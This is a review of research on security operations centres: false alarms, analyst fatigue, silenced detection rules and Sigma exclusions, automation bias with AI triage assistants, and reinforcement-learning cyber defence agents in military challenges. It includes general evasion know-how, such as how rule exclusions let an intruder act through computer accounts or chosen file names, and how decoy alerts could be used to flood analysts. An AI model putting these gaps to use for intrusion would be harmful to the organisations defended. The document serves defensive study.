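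Later writers have made the figure sound more general. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) attributes false positive rates approaching 99 per cent to "analysts themselves", as if several had reported them. The original survey suggests that rates vary widely. One respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, which agrees with the lead analyst, but another said 50 in 200.

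The Illinois figures are beginning to change in a similar way as other papers cite them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran write that between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day, of which 0.01 per cent corresponded to true attacks. The summary by Yang and colleagues is easy to read this way, but the two daily totals are averages for different periods, and the researchers sorted alerts by cause only in the period with fewer alerts.

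Commercial surveys need more caution. The FireEye survey that Erbacher cites came from a company that sold detection products and stood to gain if customers believed their existing tools produced too many useless alerts. The respondents were executives, who may know less about the daily alert queue than the analysts who work through it. The survey recorded their answers and did not count alerts in their systems.

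The survey's benchmark of 10,000 alerts a month is about 330 a day, close to the number that one of the teams in *Alert Alchemy* could handle. A total alone cannot show whether a team is overloaded, because that also depends on the number of analysts and the time each alert takes.

Surveys that report how many alerts a team "ignores" have a further weakness, because the word covers several cases. Software may have merged the alert with a duplicate, or the rule behind it may exist only to provide background information. An analyst may have recognised a scheduled test and closed the alert in a second, or the team may have run out of time to open it. Only the last case is a sign of overload, so a survey that does not separate them gives little evidence that analysts are overlooking attacks.

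### Tired analysts and missed attacks

In 2013 criminals stole customers' payment card data from the American retailer Target. A detector that Target had bought from FireEye some months earlier identified the malware, and a SOC in Bangalore passed the alert to another in Minneapolis, which took no action. The reasons are uncertain. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the alarm. That is plausible, but distrust of a new product is different from exhaustion after a long series of false alarms, and the two would need different remedies.

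In the Illinois records, the SOC confirmed 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, and its network alerts led it to seven of them. The detector missed the other four, so the analysts had no relevant network alert to overlook. The SOC learned of these attacks from the account owners or from other people and tools. All four involved a stolen account, and the intruders mostly did things that left few traces on the network, such as taking a small amount of data or sending a few phishing emails.

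However, these records cannot rule out fatigue, because they include an attack only if somebody eventually discovered it. If an analyst dismissed a true alert and nobody noticed the intruder later, that alert would probably be among the millions with no known cause.

The records show delays. During the November 2021 intrusion, the first alert came at 3.44 a.m., and an analyst cut off the server at 7.11. In the centre's reports on attacks since 2002, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but staff discovered most attacks during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 a.m. They made the most discoveries on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays. The simplest explanation is that fewer people were on duty at night and at weekends, although a small night shift may also tire more quickly.

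Analysts can misjudge attacks even with a short queue. In April 2025, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese gave 12 analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe half an hour to judge six cases (*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 2026). The cases came from the SOC's own past alerts, and two were attacks. The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions. On the two attacks, they were right in 19 of 24 decisions, wrong in four, and gave no answer in one.

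The same analysts gave a valid explanation for only 22 of their 60 correct decisions. In one case, developers' ordinary activity had set off alerts because of a special firewall rule. Eleven of the 12 analysts recognised it as harmless, but only one explained why. Some said the activity had felt normal. Relying on that feeling could be a weakness against an intruder who uses a stolen account, because much of what the intruder does will also feel normal. A wrong dismissal is also harder for a colleague to catch when the analyst can't explain it.

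Many participants complained of missing information. Nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the SOC's equipment database, but they had trouble finding it in the time available. Presenting the evidence better might therefore prevent some mistakes that a shorter queue would not.

The exercise was small, and its scoring is open to question. In both attacks, software had already blocked the connection or isolated the file, so an analyst might reasonably have thought that no threat remained. Moosmann and colleagues also list one case as a false alarm but call it a true alarm in a footnote. The exercise did not test fatigue, because nobody had to work through a long queue of alerts first. To measure the effect of false alarms, researchers must compare people who face different proportions of false alarms, as some laboratory experiments have done.

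Research on burnout points to causes beyond the number of alerts. Sundaramurthy and colleagues, who placed trained observers inside SOCs as working analysts, described burnout as a cycle of human, technical and managerial problems. Some employers judge analysts by how many cases they close, which gives even analysts who aren't tired a reason to dismiss alerts quickly. Employers could change this measure while keeping the same detectors.

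Pressure can also make analysts too cautious. An engineer at one security company told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts were afraid not to report suspicious alerts to customers, so they reported a great many. When analysts are afraid in this way and receive many doubtful alerts, they escalate some needlessly and pass the false alarms on to the customer's staff.

Analysts do sometimes dismiss true alerts, then, but the published records and interviews do not establish how often false alarms are the cause.

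### Silenced rules and missed attacks

False alarms can lead to missed intrusions even if every analyst stays attentive. When a rule produces too many of them, staff may switch it off or narrow it, and an attack it would have caught then raises no alert.

The people who manage rules have a strong reason to do this, because they see false alarms at once and may never learn of a missed attack. Vermeer and colleagues interviewed 17 of them. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned its false positives, but only three named missed attacks as a main concern. One of the three worked in incident response, where a missed attack eventually becomes an emergency. An analyst at another organisation said of noisy rules that "we will turn off the rule if it goes haywire".

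One company tests new rules on the traffic of several of its largest customers. If a rule raises no alerts there, the company assumes it is probably well written and puts it into service. The test protects the SOC from floods of false alarms, but a rule with a mistake that stopped it from detecting anything would also pass.

Staff can keep a rule switched on but add an exclusion, so that it ignores a particular circumstance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied exclusions in Sigma, a public collection of detection rules with contributors from many organisations. One rule raises an alert when somebody deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of Microsoft's Defender antivirus program. Defender's own upgrades also did this, which caused repeated false alarms. In December 2022 a maintainer excluded all accounts with names ending in a dollar sign, which Windows uses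 for a computer's own account. That stopped the false alarms, but an intruder acting through the computer's account can now delete the tasks without setting off this rule.

Such exclusions accumulate. In 8,234 changes to the logic of Sigma rules over nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 87 per cent of exclusions remain in force after three years. They suggest that exclusions persist because staff usually review a rule in response to an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would have prompted the review.

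Maintainers do not seem to prioritise the most dangerous gaps. When a rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular method of attack, its exclusions lasted about as long as any others. Of these 71 exclusions, 63 were still in place at the end of the study. An intruder without administrator's rights could also exploit about 64 per cent of the exclusions based on file locations, just by choosing a suitable file name.

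These figures describe the text of rules, and nobody has counted the intrusions that the exclusions hid. An old exclusion may still be correct, because the harmless program that prompted it may still be in use. Organisations that adopt Sigma rules can edit them, and another detector may catch what one rule ignores. The method for spotting exclusions also makes mistakes. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 83 per cent of the changes that the method had flagged were genuine. The study gives good evidence that opportunities for intrusions to go undetected build up, but it does not show how often attackers use them.

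Rewriting a noisy rule can reduce false alarms with less loss of detection. For example, Teuwen and Zambon propose that the ColdFusion rule raise an alert only if the server's reply indicates that it granted access. They also recommend limiting repeated alerts about the same source. An experienced analyst at the SOC applied such principles to some of its noisiest rules, and the SOC ran the old and new versions for 27 days. The new versions raised about 167,000 fewer alerts, a reduction of 98 per cent.

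On a public set of test traffic, the rewritten rules caught the same successful attacks as the originals but no longer raised alerts about a failed attempt to guess passwords or about scans that found nothing. Most companies would probably welcome that. Armed forces might want to record failed attempts, since these can reveal what an opponent is interested in, but they need not send each one to an analyst.

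Removing old rules to save work risks missing real incidents. Ten of the SOC's 42 incidents set off only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One old rule, written for the Zeus malware, detected a different infection that behaved similarly. The SOC told the researchers that it had reported every incident, but it based this on its dealings with customers, who may not have known of every intrusion either.

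### What carries over to military teams

Five of the 21 people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed worked at an in-house SOC in the British defence sector. The head of information security there said it had an advantage over companies that monitor outside customers because an analyst could turn round and ask the SOC manager about an alert. In a large force spread over many bases, the person who knows what a server is for may be much harder to reach.

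Secrecy makes harmless activity harder to recognise. An engineer at a British aerospace SOC said that analysts might never see a customer's network diagrams because they are classified. Without a diagram, an analyst may not know whether a computer scanning its neighbours is part of an attack or an authorised test. Interviewees also said that requiring security clearances made recruitment harder, so a military team may have fewer people to resolve such questions.

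A government SOC in the study by Vermeer and colleagues used a system that blocked any traffic matching a rule, but false alarms cut off legitimate traffic and the equipment slowed the network. The SOC switched to a system that only raises alerts. Its manager still worried about false alarms, but now because of the work and fatigue they caused analysts.

Direct evidence about fatigue in military and intelligence staff is scarce. In 2018 Dykstra and Paul published a survey of stress among tactical cyber operators at the US National Security Agency. These operators carry out particular operations, whereas SOC analysts judge a continuing stream of alerts. The survey is therefore relevant to how demanding cyber work can be, but it does not measure how false alarms affect the people who triage them.

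Large military networks probably also produce more alerts than their staff could read individually, since a single monitoring tool at one research centre in Illinois did. The number that reaches each analyst depends on how much the software blocks, groups or discards, which none of these studies measured on a military network.

Military analysts can also expect many benign triggers. Exercises, red teams and sudden deployments create legitimate activity that resembles an attack, and old equipment sets off rules about outdated software. Failed attempts should make up a smaller share of alerts on a separate network such as SIPRNet than they did in Illinois, because strangers on the internet cannot scan it directly. Without any failed attempts, benign triggers would have made up 67 per cent of the Illinois centre's alerts instead of 49 per cent.

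False alarms plausibly lead military analysts to overlook attacks, but this is unproven. The evidence about silenced rules is a more immediate reason for concern, because armed forces use the same kinds of rules and have the same incentive to silence them. A state's intelligence service can also read the Sigma collection, including every exclusion in it.

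## Experiments on people who judge alerts

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of false alarms using records from working SOCs, because teams that receive more false alarms also differ in staffing, training and equipment. In an experiment, researchers can assign people at random to different sets of alerts or different software, so a large difference in the groups' results probably comes from what the researchers varied. Most participants so far have been students or other novices, who judged simplified alerts for an hour or two.

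### Half false or mostly false

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested 51 people, recruited mostly through computing courses and mailing lists at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. Each participant played a junior analyst and decided whether to escalate each of 50 "impossible travel" alerts, which flag logins to one account from two cities too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time. One alert showed logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. A playbook listed typical travel times and innocent explanations, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

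Half the alerts were false for 25 of the participants, and 43 of the 50 alerts (86 per cent) were false for the other 26. None of the participants knew how reliable the detector was or learned whether their answers were right.

| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, median | 83% | 86% |
| Recall, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Precision, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time on the task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
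| Correct decisions, mean | 75% | 76% |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not. Layman and Roden conclude that cutting the share of false alerts to 50 per cent would make analysts substantially more accurate.

That conclusion is too strong, because precision falls automatically when fewer alerts are true. A person who escalates 83 per cent of attacks and 21 per cent of harmless alerts would have a precision of 80 per cent on the first set of alerts and 39 per cent on the second, with no change in judgement. This effect could explain nearly all the fall in precision. Both groups also made about the same share of correct decisions, as the last row of the table shows, which supports this reading.

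The mixture of alerts may also explain part of the extra time. It alone would explain all of it if a false alert took about 24 seconds to judge and a true one about 8. That gap is large but plausible, since ruling out every innocent explanation may take longer than spotting an obvious attack. Layman and Roden acknowledge that they have not yet compared the two times.

Whatever the cause, the false alarms would waste a SOC's effort. A typical participant in the first group escalated about 21 attacks and 5 false alarms, while one in the second escalated 6 attacks and 12 false alarms. Senior analysts reviewing the second group's escalations would therefore spend most of their time on harmless cases. One participant in that group admitted to escalating many more alerts than seemed necessary, to avoid missing a threat.

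The evidence is weaker on whether more false alarms led people to miss more or fewer attacks. Median recall was slightly higher in the group with more false alarms, but mean recall was nine percentage points lower. Each person in that group saw only seven attacks, so missing one lowered their recall by 14 points. An experiment of this size could easily fail to detect a moderate decline in recall.

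The experiment also could not test alert fatigue, which in a SOC would build up over shifts and months, among people who have learned from experience that most alerts need no action. The whole session lasted about an hour, including training and questionnaires, and nobody spent more than 32 minutes on the alerts. Participants became faster as they worked, which might mean they were learning or tiring. The group with more false alarms did not report significantly more frustration.

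In *Cry Wolf* (2020), an earlier paper on the test materials, Roden and Layman classed seven of the first group's alerts and two of the second group's as too hard. Four of the seven involved mobile phones, which may connect through their home city while the owner is abroad. The playbook explained this only near the end, and participants may not have read that far.

### Very rare attacks

Detection did fall in an experiment with far fewer attacks. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants each handled 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were attacks, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. According to the security company Kaspersky, the participants were 33 students. Each participant at the 1 per cent rate received only three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, the result for that rate depends on about 33 attack emails.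 However, psychologists have found the same pattern, called the prevalence effect, in other kinds of search.

The two experiments are compatible. Together, they suggest that people may start to miss more attacks only when attacks are much rarer than in Layman and Roden's harder condition, where they made up 14 per cent of alerts. Working SOCs are closer to the 1 per cent condition, or see an even lower share of attacks. In the Illinois records, successful attacks caused about 0.01 per cent of alerts.

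Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which automation that stops more attacks makes people worse at noticing the rest. An email filter that blocks most malicious messages, for example, makes attacks rarer among the messages that reach staff, which should make staff less alert to them. Software that removes false alarms has the opposite effect, because attacks then make up a larger share of what analysts see. An opponent could exploit the paradox by setting off large numbers of harmless alerts before an attack.

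The share of attacks among the alerts people see in training may also affect how well they judge later ones. Layman and Roden describe a 2012 experiment in which Dutt and colleagues trained one group on a set of alerts in which 52 per cent were threats and another on a set in which 12 per cent were. Both groups then judged a new set, in which 32 per cent were threats. The group that had seen more threats in training caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms, so its members had become better at telling threats from harmless alerts. This is a reason to train military analysts on exercises with many attacks, since a quiet network may give them little practice. The experiment does not show how long the benefit would last once analysts returned to a queue with almost no attacks.

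### Long watches

Radar operators in the Second World War became much less likely to notice signals as their watch went on, according to MITRE's research review *The Watching*. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Hundreds of laboratory studies have reproduced it, and it sometimes begins within five minutes.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory brought this research to network defence. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2014) studied the effects of the rate of events and the share that were attacks. They concluded that designers need to keep the workload within what security staff can process. In another article, Sawyer and colleagues warned that an opponent could use deception to exploit the limits of human attention.

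These studies apply best to someone watching a live display. A radar signal may vanish before the operator looks up, but an alert normally stays in the queue until somebody opens it. Triage also requires reasoning, not just watching. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* found little decline in that kind of work, despite the long record of declines in other tasks. An analyst's accuracy may therefore not fall as steeply over a shift as a radar operator's. The danger from lapses in attention is probably greatest for staff who supervise automated responses, because they may have nothing to do for long periods and then only moments to intervene.

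### Whether a human filter helps

Most of these experiments compare people with one another, but Sommestad and Hunstad (2013), in *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator*, asked whether a person improves on the detector. In their experiment at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, attackers targeted five computer networks over four days. They compared the detector's alerts with those that remained after a system administrator reviewed its output.

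By removing false alarms, the administrator significantly raised the share of alerts that corresponded to attacks, without significantly reducing the chance of detecting an attack. This is direct evidence from a military research body that having a person filter alerts can be useful. A person who only reviews a detector's alerts cannot recover an attack that it missed, so at best their review leaves recall unchanged. The administrator may still have dismissed some true alerts, and a tired or less skilled person might dismiss more.

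Better displays can make such a filter faster. In *Coordinated Displays to Assist Cyber Defenders* (2016), a study at the Air Force Research Laboratory, Vieane, Funke and colleagues asked novices to judge 45 alerts on a simulated Air Force network. Five were easy alerts that checked whether participants were paying attention. Each of the others required four to six pieces of evidence from network traffic records or a list of computers. Half the participants had to find the relevant entries themselves by comparing times. For the other half, clicking on an alert highlighted the traffic from around the same time and any computers that might be involved.

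The linked displays cut the average time from 86 to 44 minutes. The median participant found 9.5 of the 10 attacks, up from 8.5, and both groups correctly dismissed 27 of the 30 harmless alerts. These figures cover the 44 people who passed the attention check. Experienced analysts would probably gain less, as Vieane and colleagues expect, because they already know where to look. The result still supports the suspicion from the Moosmann exercise that analysts make some mistakes because evidence is hard to find, even when their queue is short. The software gave no verdict, so participants still had to decide what the evidence meant.

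### Sharing the work with software

In *Cognitive Augmentation for Network Defense*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Emge (2013) varied how much of the response the software handled. Nineteen volunteer administrators defended a small simulated network in four 20-minute runs, each with a different level of automation. Some used ordinary desktop programs, and others used a mobile app that recommended an action for each alert they had to handle.

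| Share of alerts the software handled | Alerts resolved, mobile app | Alerts resolved, desktop |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 94% |
| About three-quarters | 96% | 74% |
| Almost none | 69% | 22% |
| None | 67% | 20% |

The 99 per cent figure excludes one run in which the software failed and the administrator did not notice. In that run, 67.5 per cent of the alerts went unresolved. Emge also saw participants reading papers and talking to other people while the software did all the work, even though each run was short.

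Emge attributes the unnoticed failure to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. This bias can lead people to act on bad advice or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no warning. The unnoticed failure resembles the second error, but it was an unplanned breakdown in a single run, so it shows only that supervision can fail, not how often. To measure how often, researchers would need to make the software fail on purpose for many participants.

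For the mobile app, Emge recommends letting software handle about three-quarters of the alerts so that the administrator stays involved. However, the number of alerts resolved at this level did not differ significantly from full automation on the mobile app, and full automation resolved significantly more on the desktop. Emge judged involvement partly by counting the extra actions that administrators took, but an administrator might take none because none was needed. The experiment measured only whether alerts were resolved, not the harm from blocking legitimate activity. It is therefore better evidence that people cannot keep up with alerts by hand than that software should act alone.

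Even when people did all the work, the mobile app raised the share of alerts resolved from 20 to 67 per cent. This may be partly because it gathered the information in one place, as in the experiment with linked displays. But the app also recommended actions, which Emge thought encouraged automation bias. The results do not show how much each effect contributed.

A larger study, Cooke's *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation and Reliability* (2019), found no significant effect of the detector's reliability on performance. It assigned 172 psychology students to simulated detectors that were right 60, 80 or 95 per cent of the time. The students caught fewer than 40 per cent of attacks at every level of reliability, and correctly answered only about 5 per cent of questions about the state of the network. The task was probably too hard for them, so the result is not evidence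 that reliability is unimportant to trained staff.

### The Navy's test of response tools

The US Navy's third prize challenge, AI ATAC 3, tested six commercial tools for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) with people who judge alerts in their jobs. A SOAR tool collects evidence from other security software, runs a prepared sequence of steps and fills in the ticket that records an investigation. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, Rice and colleagues, 2022) reports the study, which recruited 21 participants from four Navy security operations centres and three from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Navy funded the study and offered $750,000 to the winning vendor.

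Participants worked on a simulated network of about 50 machines, with and without the tools. In one task, they judged whether an intrusion alert was true and identified the affected computers, which took about an hour without a tool. In another, they looked up a suspicious file on a public malware-checking service and recorded whether it was benign, suspicious or malicious. This took about 15 minutes by hand and almost no time with a tool, because software could do every step.

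Four of the six tools clearly reduced the average investigation time, and the other two did not increase it. But participants produced less complete and accurate tickets with every tool than by hand. The tools filled in some fields for one investigation and left them blank for the next. Bridges and colleagues suspect that participants trusted the automatic entries, which would be a form of automation bias, but they did not test this separately. Even when an analyst reaches the right verdict, a poor ticket can cause trouble later in armed forces, since staff rotate often and a colleague at another base may have to continue the investigation.

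Participants tended to do slightly worse with the tools they preferred, and the most popular tool produced poor tickets. Automation was the feature they wanted most before the test, but after using the tools, several worried about having too much of it, and one wanted to review each ticket before the software closed it.

The researchers also cut the tools off from the internet, as might happen on a ship. One tool finished its work and warned which searches had failed. Three stalled, one of them without an error message, and a cloud-based tool could not start. The sixth finished normally but gave a wrong result. This failure is the most dangerous for an analyst who relies on the tool, because nothing on the screen gives a reason to check the result.

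These results probably understate what the tools can do in a SOC that has used them for months. Vendors had only 13 working days to prepare and install each tool, and many of the faults looked fixable. Most participants tried only two or three tools, and practice may have helped them with the later ones. The tools also predate current language-model agents.

### AI assistants and wrong verdicts

Microsoft has run two randomised trials of its security assistants. In the first, Edelman and colleagues (2023) gave novice analysts access to Security Copilot, which uses a language model. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that the trial had 149 participants and that the assistant made analysts about 26 per cent faster and 7 per cent more accurate. The survey gives these figures less weight because Microsoft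 was evaluating its own product and the trial was not blinded.

The second trial is more informative because it included wrong verdicts. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that assesses emails that staff have reported as possible phishing. The participants were 167 professional security analysts from outside the company, who earned more for fast and accurate work. Each judged 25 emails. One group worked without the agent, and a second saw its verdicts and reasons. A third received the emails with those the agent had classified as malicious first, but did not know about the agent.

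The agent had classified all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono created errors by reversing some of its verdicts and supplying plausible reasons for the new ones. Every queue included one attack labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. The second group knew that about 80 per cent of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

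Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes and nobody reviews the emails it clears. The gain was about threefold when the agent had 80 per cent precision and recall and a fifth of the emails were malicious. In both cases, about 83 per cent of the gain came from skipping the cleared emails, and the rest came from showing analysts the agent's verdicts and reasons.

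The next table compares the share of decisions that matched the agent's verdict in the group that saw the verdicts and the group that worked without them.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Analysts working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly called malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Correctly called harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Wrongly called malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Wrongly called harmless | 46% | 17% |

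Neither difference for "malicious" verdicts was statistically significant, so the analysts did not simply accept those verdicts. But they showed automation bias when the agent wrongly cleared an attack, missing 46 per cent of those attacks, compared with 17 per cent for analysts working alone. The order of the emails may explain part of this gap. Analysts with the agent reached the wrongly cleared attack among 19 harmless emails at the end of the queue, where the prevalence effect could have made them less watchful.

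Trusting the agent also had benefits. Among the 20 emails that it cleared in each queue, analysts who saw its verdicts raised about four fewer false alarms and missed about 0.3 more attacks, so they avoided roughly 14 false alarms for each additional attack they missed. That could be a good trade-off for a company with a minor phishing problem, but it would be a bad one for a headquarters where a single stolen password could expose a whole network.

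In the trial, analysts caught 54 per cent of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. This is a reason to doubt Bono's conclusion that analysts should not review cleared emails because they will probably agree with the agent anyway. If the software closed those emails unseen, nobody would catch any of these attacks. If the agent flagged 80 of 100 malicious emails, for example, analysts who reviewed only the flagged ones would find about 70 of the 100, and analysts who reviewed everything would find about 81.

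Analysts spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. (The paper labels this figure as seconds, but its totals add up only in minutes.) At the trial's rates, the extra review would take them a little over an hour for each additional attack they caught. If only one email in 100 were malicious, it would take about 27 hours, and more if rarity made them less watchful. Even 27 hours could be worthwhile for the brigade in the earlier example, because an intruder nobody stopped would do as much harm as losing more than 800 hours of an analyst's time. A team without those hours could review a random sample of the cleared emails, which would at least show how often the agent was wrong.

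Other uses of language models leave more of the judgement to the analyst. According to the same 2026 survey, 45 analysts at one organisation made 3,090 requests to GPT-4 over ten months, most often to explain a command or to write or edit text. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 analysts worked with AI summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that the model wrote alone often contained errors or left out critical details. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. A system called *ContextBuddy* (2025) leaves even more to the analyst. It shows evidence for and against each type of intrusion, and its designers left out recommendations because these can lead people to rely on the software too much.

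### Who is prone to automation bias

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and the survey suggests that many other participants had little reason to check the advice. Bono's trial is an important exception because its participants were professionals with a financial reason to be accurate.

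The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. In a security operations centre, an analyst can usually accept a detector's clearance of an alert with one click but may have to search several systems to overturn it. Software that puts the evidence beside the verdict might therefore reduce automation bias as well as save time.

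Direct evidence about military personnel comes from a different task, identifying military targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone than the public to misjudge the advice, and their trust in the algorithm better matched its reliability.

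The result is evidence against the idea that military culture makes people defer to machines. It does not show that West Point's training was the cause, because the academy selects its students and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The cadets also made isolated decisions in a 12-minute survey, whereas a SOC analyst may see the same software be right hundreds of times before it makes a serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A military user could test for this by occasionally planting a wrongly cleared alert in its analysts' normal queue and recording how many notice it.

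## Trials of automated response by armed forces

Several armed forces have funded research into software that chooses and carries out responses to attacks. Researchers cannot let an untrained program experiment on a network that people depend on, so most of the evidence comes from simulations. A few trials have used real operating systems on test networks.

### How a defence agent learns

Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand run a joint defence research programme that sets researchers a series of public problems called the CAGE challenges. Entrants build a program that defends a simulated network against a scripted attacker. The first two challenges used a small office network and the third used a group of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). The fourth, in 2024, comes closest to a military operation. It simulates a headquarters,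 a contractor's network where the attacker starts, and two deployed networks whose importance changes as a mission progresses. Five agents each defend part of this system.

The organisers designed the challenges for reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of its part of the network. For each computer, it includes two possible warnings from an intrusion detector, one about a malicious program and one about a malicious connection. It also gives the mission phase and the zones that may communicate with each other. It does not show which computers the attacker actually controls.

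The agent can then examine a computer in two steps, remove a malicious program in three, or restore the whole computer to a known good state in five. It can also set up a decoy, block traffic between zones, or wait.

Next, the simulator works out what the attacker and the simulated users do, and calculates the reward. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that users sometimes fall for phishing, which can let the attacker into a random computer. The agents lose points when users cannot work or reach a service, when the attacker damages a service, and when the agents block traffic that users need. After many steps, a training program adjusts the agent so that it is more likely to repeat the actions that led to smaller losses.

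The agent has to learn from practice when to act on a warning, because its designers don't give it a threshold. Its decisions have to roughly match those of the expected-cost rule, and what it learns depends on the penalties the designers chose.

Designers also choose how much weight an agent gives to future losses. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) reduces the weight of a loss by 3 per cent for each step of delay, so a loss 100 steps away counts for about 5 per cent of an immediate one. Such discounting is common and makes training easier, but it could teach an agent to tolerate an intruder who does no damage for months, as Volt Typhoon might.

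### Scores in the fourth challenge

A standard agent has a fixed set of inputs and outputs for each computer it defends, so engineers must retrain it when the network changes size. This would be a serious problem for a headquarters that moves and adds equipment. Dudman and Bull, of the British company Riskaware, designed an agent that summarises a network of any size in 70 numbers. The agent then chooses a general instruction, such as to restore the most compromised computer, and ordinary code uses the detector's warnings to decide which computer that is.

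Each type of agent trained for about a million steps, equivalent to 2,000 missions, and was then tested on 100 missions. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Defender | Average score |
|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Standard trained agents | −2,825 |
| Transferable agents, trained separately for each part | −2,773 |
| One transferable agent, copied to every part | −2,048 |

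The single transferable agent lost 69 per cent fewer points than a defence that did nothing. It acted in 6 to 7 per cent of steps, compared with about a third for the standard agents. However, it had trained in every part of the network it later defended. The test therefore shows that one agent can handle networks of different sizes, but not that it can defend a network it has never trained on.

Other agents have scored much better. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, re-ran two trained agents, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which lost about 191 and 131 points. When the researchers made the scripted attacker take control of computers faster and spend more of its time damaging services, both agents' losses rose about sixfold, to 1,116 and 843 points. A hostile state will not follow the challenge's script, so a military buyer should give more weight to the scores against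 the harsher attacker.

Small differences in score between entries are weak evidence that one agent is better than another. Agents such as KEEP choose their actions partly at random, and Rice and colleagues calculated that this gives KEEP's average score over 100 missions a standard error of about six points. The first and second entries in the challenge were less than five points apart.

An average score can also hide rare but severe failures. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a winning entry in an earlier challenge. The entry lost an average of 8.09 points in 100-step games against its most difficult opponent. A defender lost 10 points for each step in which an attacker controlled the operational server, and the paper concludes that, on average, the server was never compromised. But if the attacker had held the server for 50 steps in one of the 1,000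 test games, those steps would have added only half a point to the average loss.

### How the choice of reward changes behaviour

Most simulators use detailed rewards, with a penalty for each compromised computer and for certain actions. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared these detailed rewards with much simpler ones. One gave the agent a point whenever no computer was compromised and nothing otherwise. Another also took away a point when every computer was compromised. For each reward, they trained 25 agents and tested each one 1,000 times.

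In a simulator called Yawning Titan, one simple reward produced much better agents than the detailed reward. Across networks of 2 to 50 computers, agents that gained a point for a clean network and lost one for total compromise allowed the attacker to control an average of 2.0 computers at a time, compared with 6.2 for agents with the detailed reward. The worst agents, with an average of 10.3, lost a point only when every computer was compromised. Agents learn less from this kind of reward as they improve, because they incur the penalty less often.

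The advantage was much smaller in a version of the second CAGE challenge, where the average fell from 1.41 compromised computers with the detailed reward to 1.29 with the simple reward for a clean network. In the worst 5 per cent of cases, agents with the simple reward had about 3.1 compromised computers, compared with 2.0 for those with the detailed reward. Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards by default and say that they lower risk, but this result is an exception.

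The two rewards also led agents to protect different things. With the simple reward, the attacker gained full control of computers in the operational zone 0.33 times per game, compared with 8.12 with the detailed reward. But it disrupted the main operational server 0.28 times per game, compared with 0.03. Bates and colleagues consider the simple reward better aligned with network security, though a commander whose mission depended on that server might reasonably prefer the detailed one.

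Agents with the simple reward restored computers less often, even though they lost no points for restoring them. This matters for false alarms because a designer might expect an agent to restore computers freely unless each restoration is penalised.

Both sets of agents benefited from an unrealistic turn order. In the standard version of Yawning Titan, the attacker moves first and the defender can clean up before the simulator calculates the reward. When Bates and colleagues varied the order, the attacker could sometimes move twice before the defender responded. The average number of compromised computers rose from 0.9 to 4.5 for agents trained with the best reward, and from 5.7 to 13.2 for those trained with the detailed one. Real attackers do not take turns, so the scores in most simulations are probably too favourable.

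### Choosing responses by explicit costs

MITRE developed an alternative that calculates the expected result of each possible response when a response is needed. Booker and Musman (2020) illustrate it in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* with a network of four computers. Two are targets, and the attacker must first take over one of the other two to reach them.

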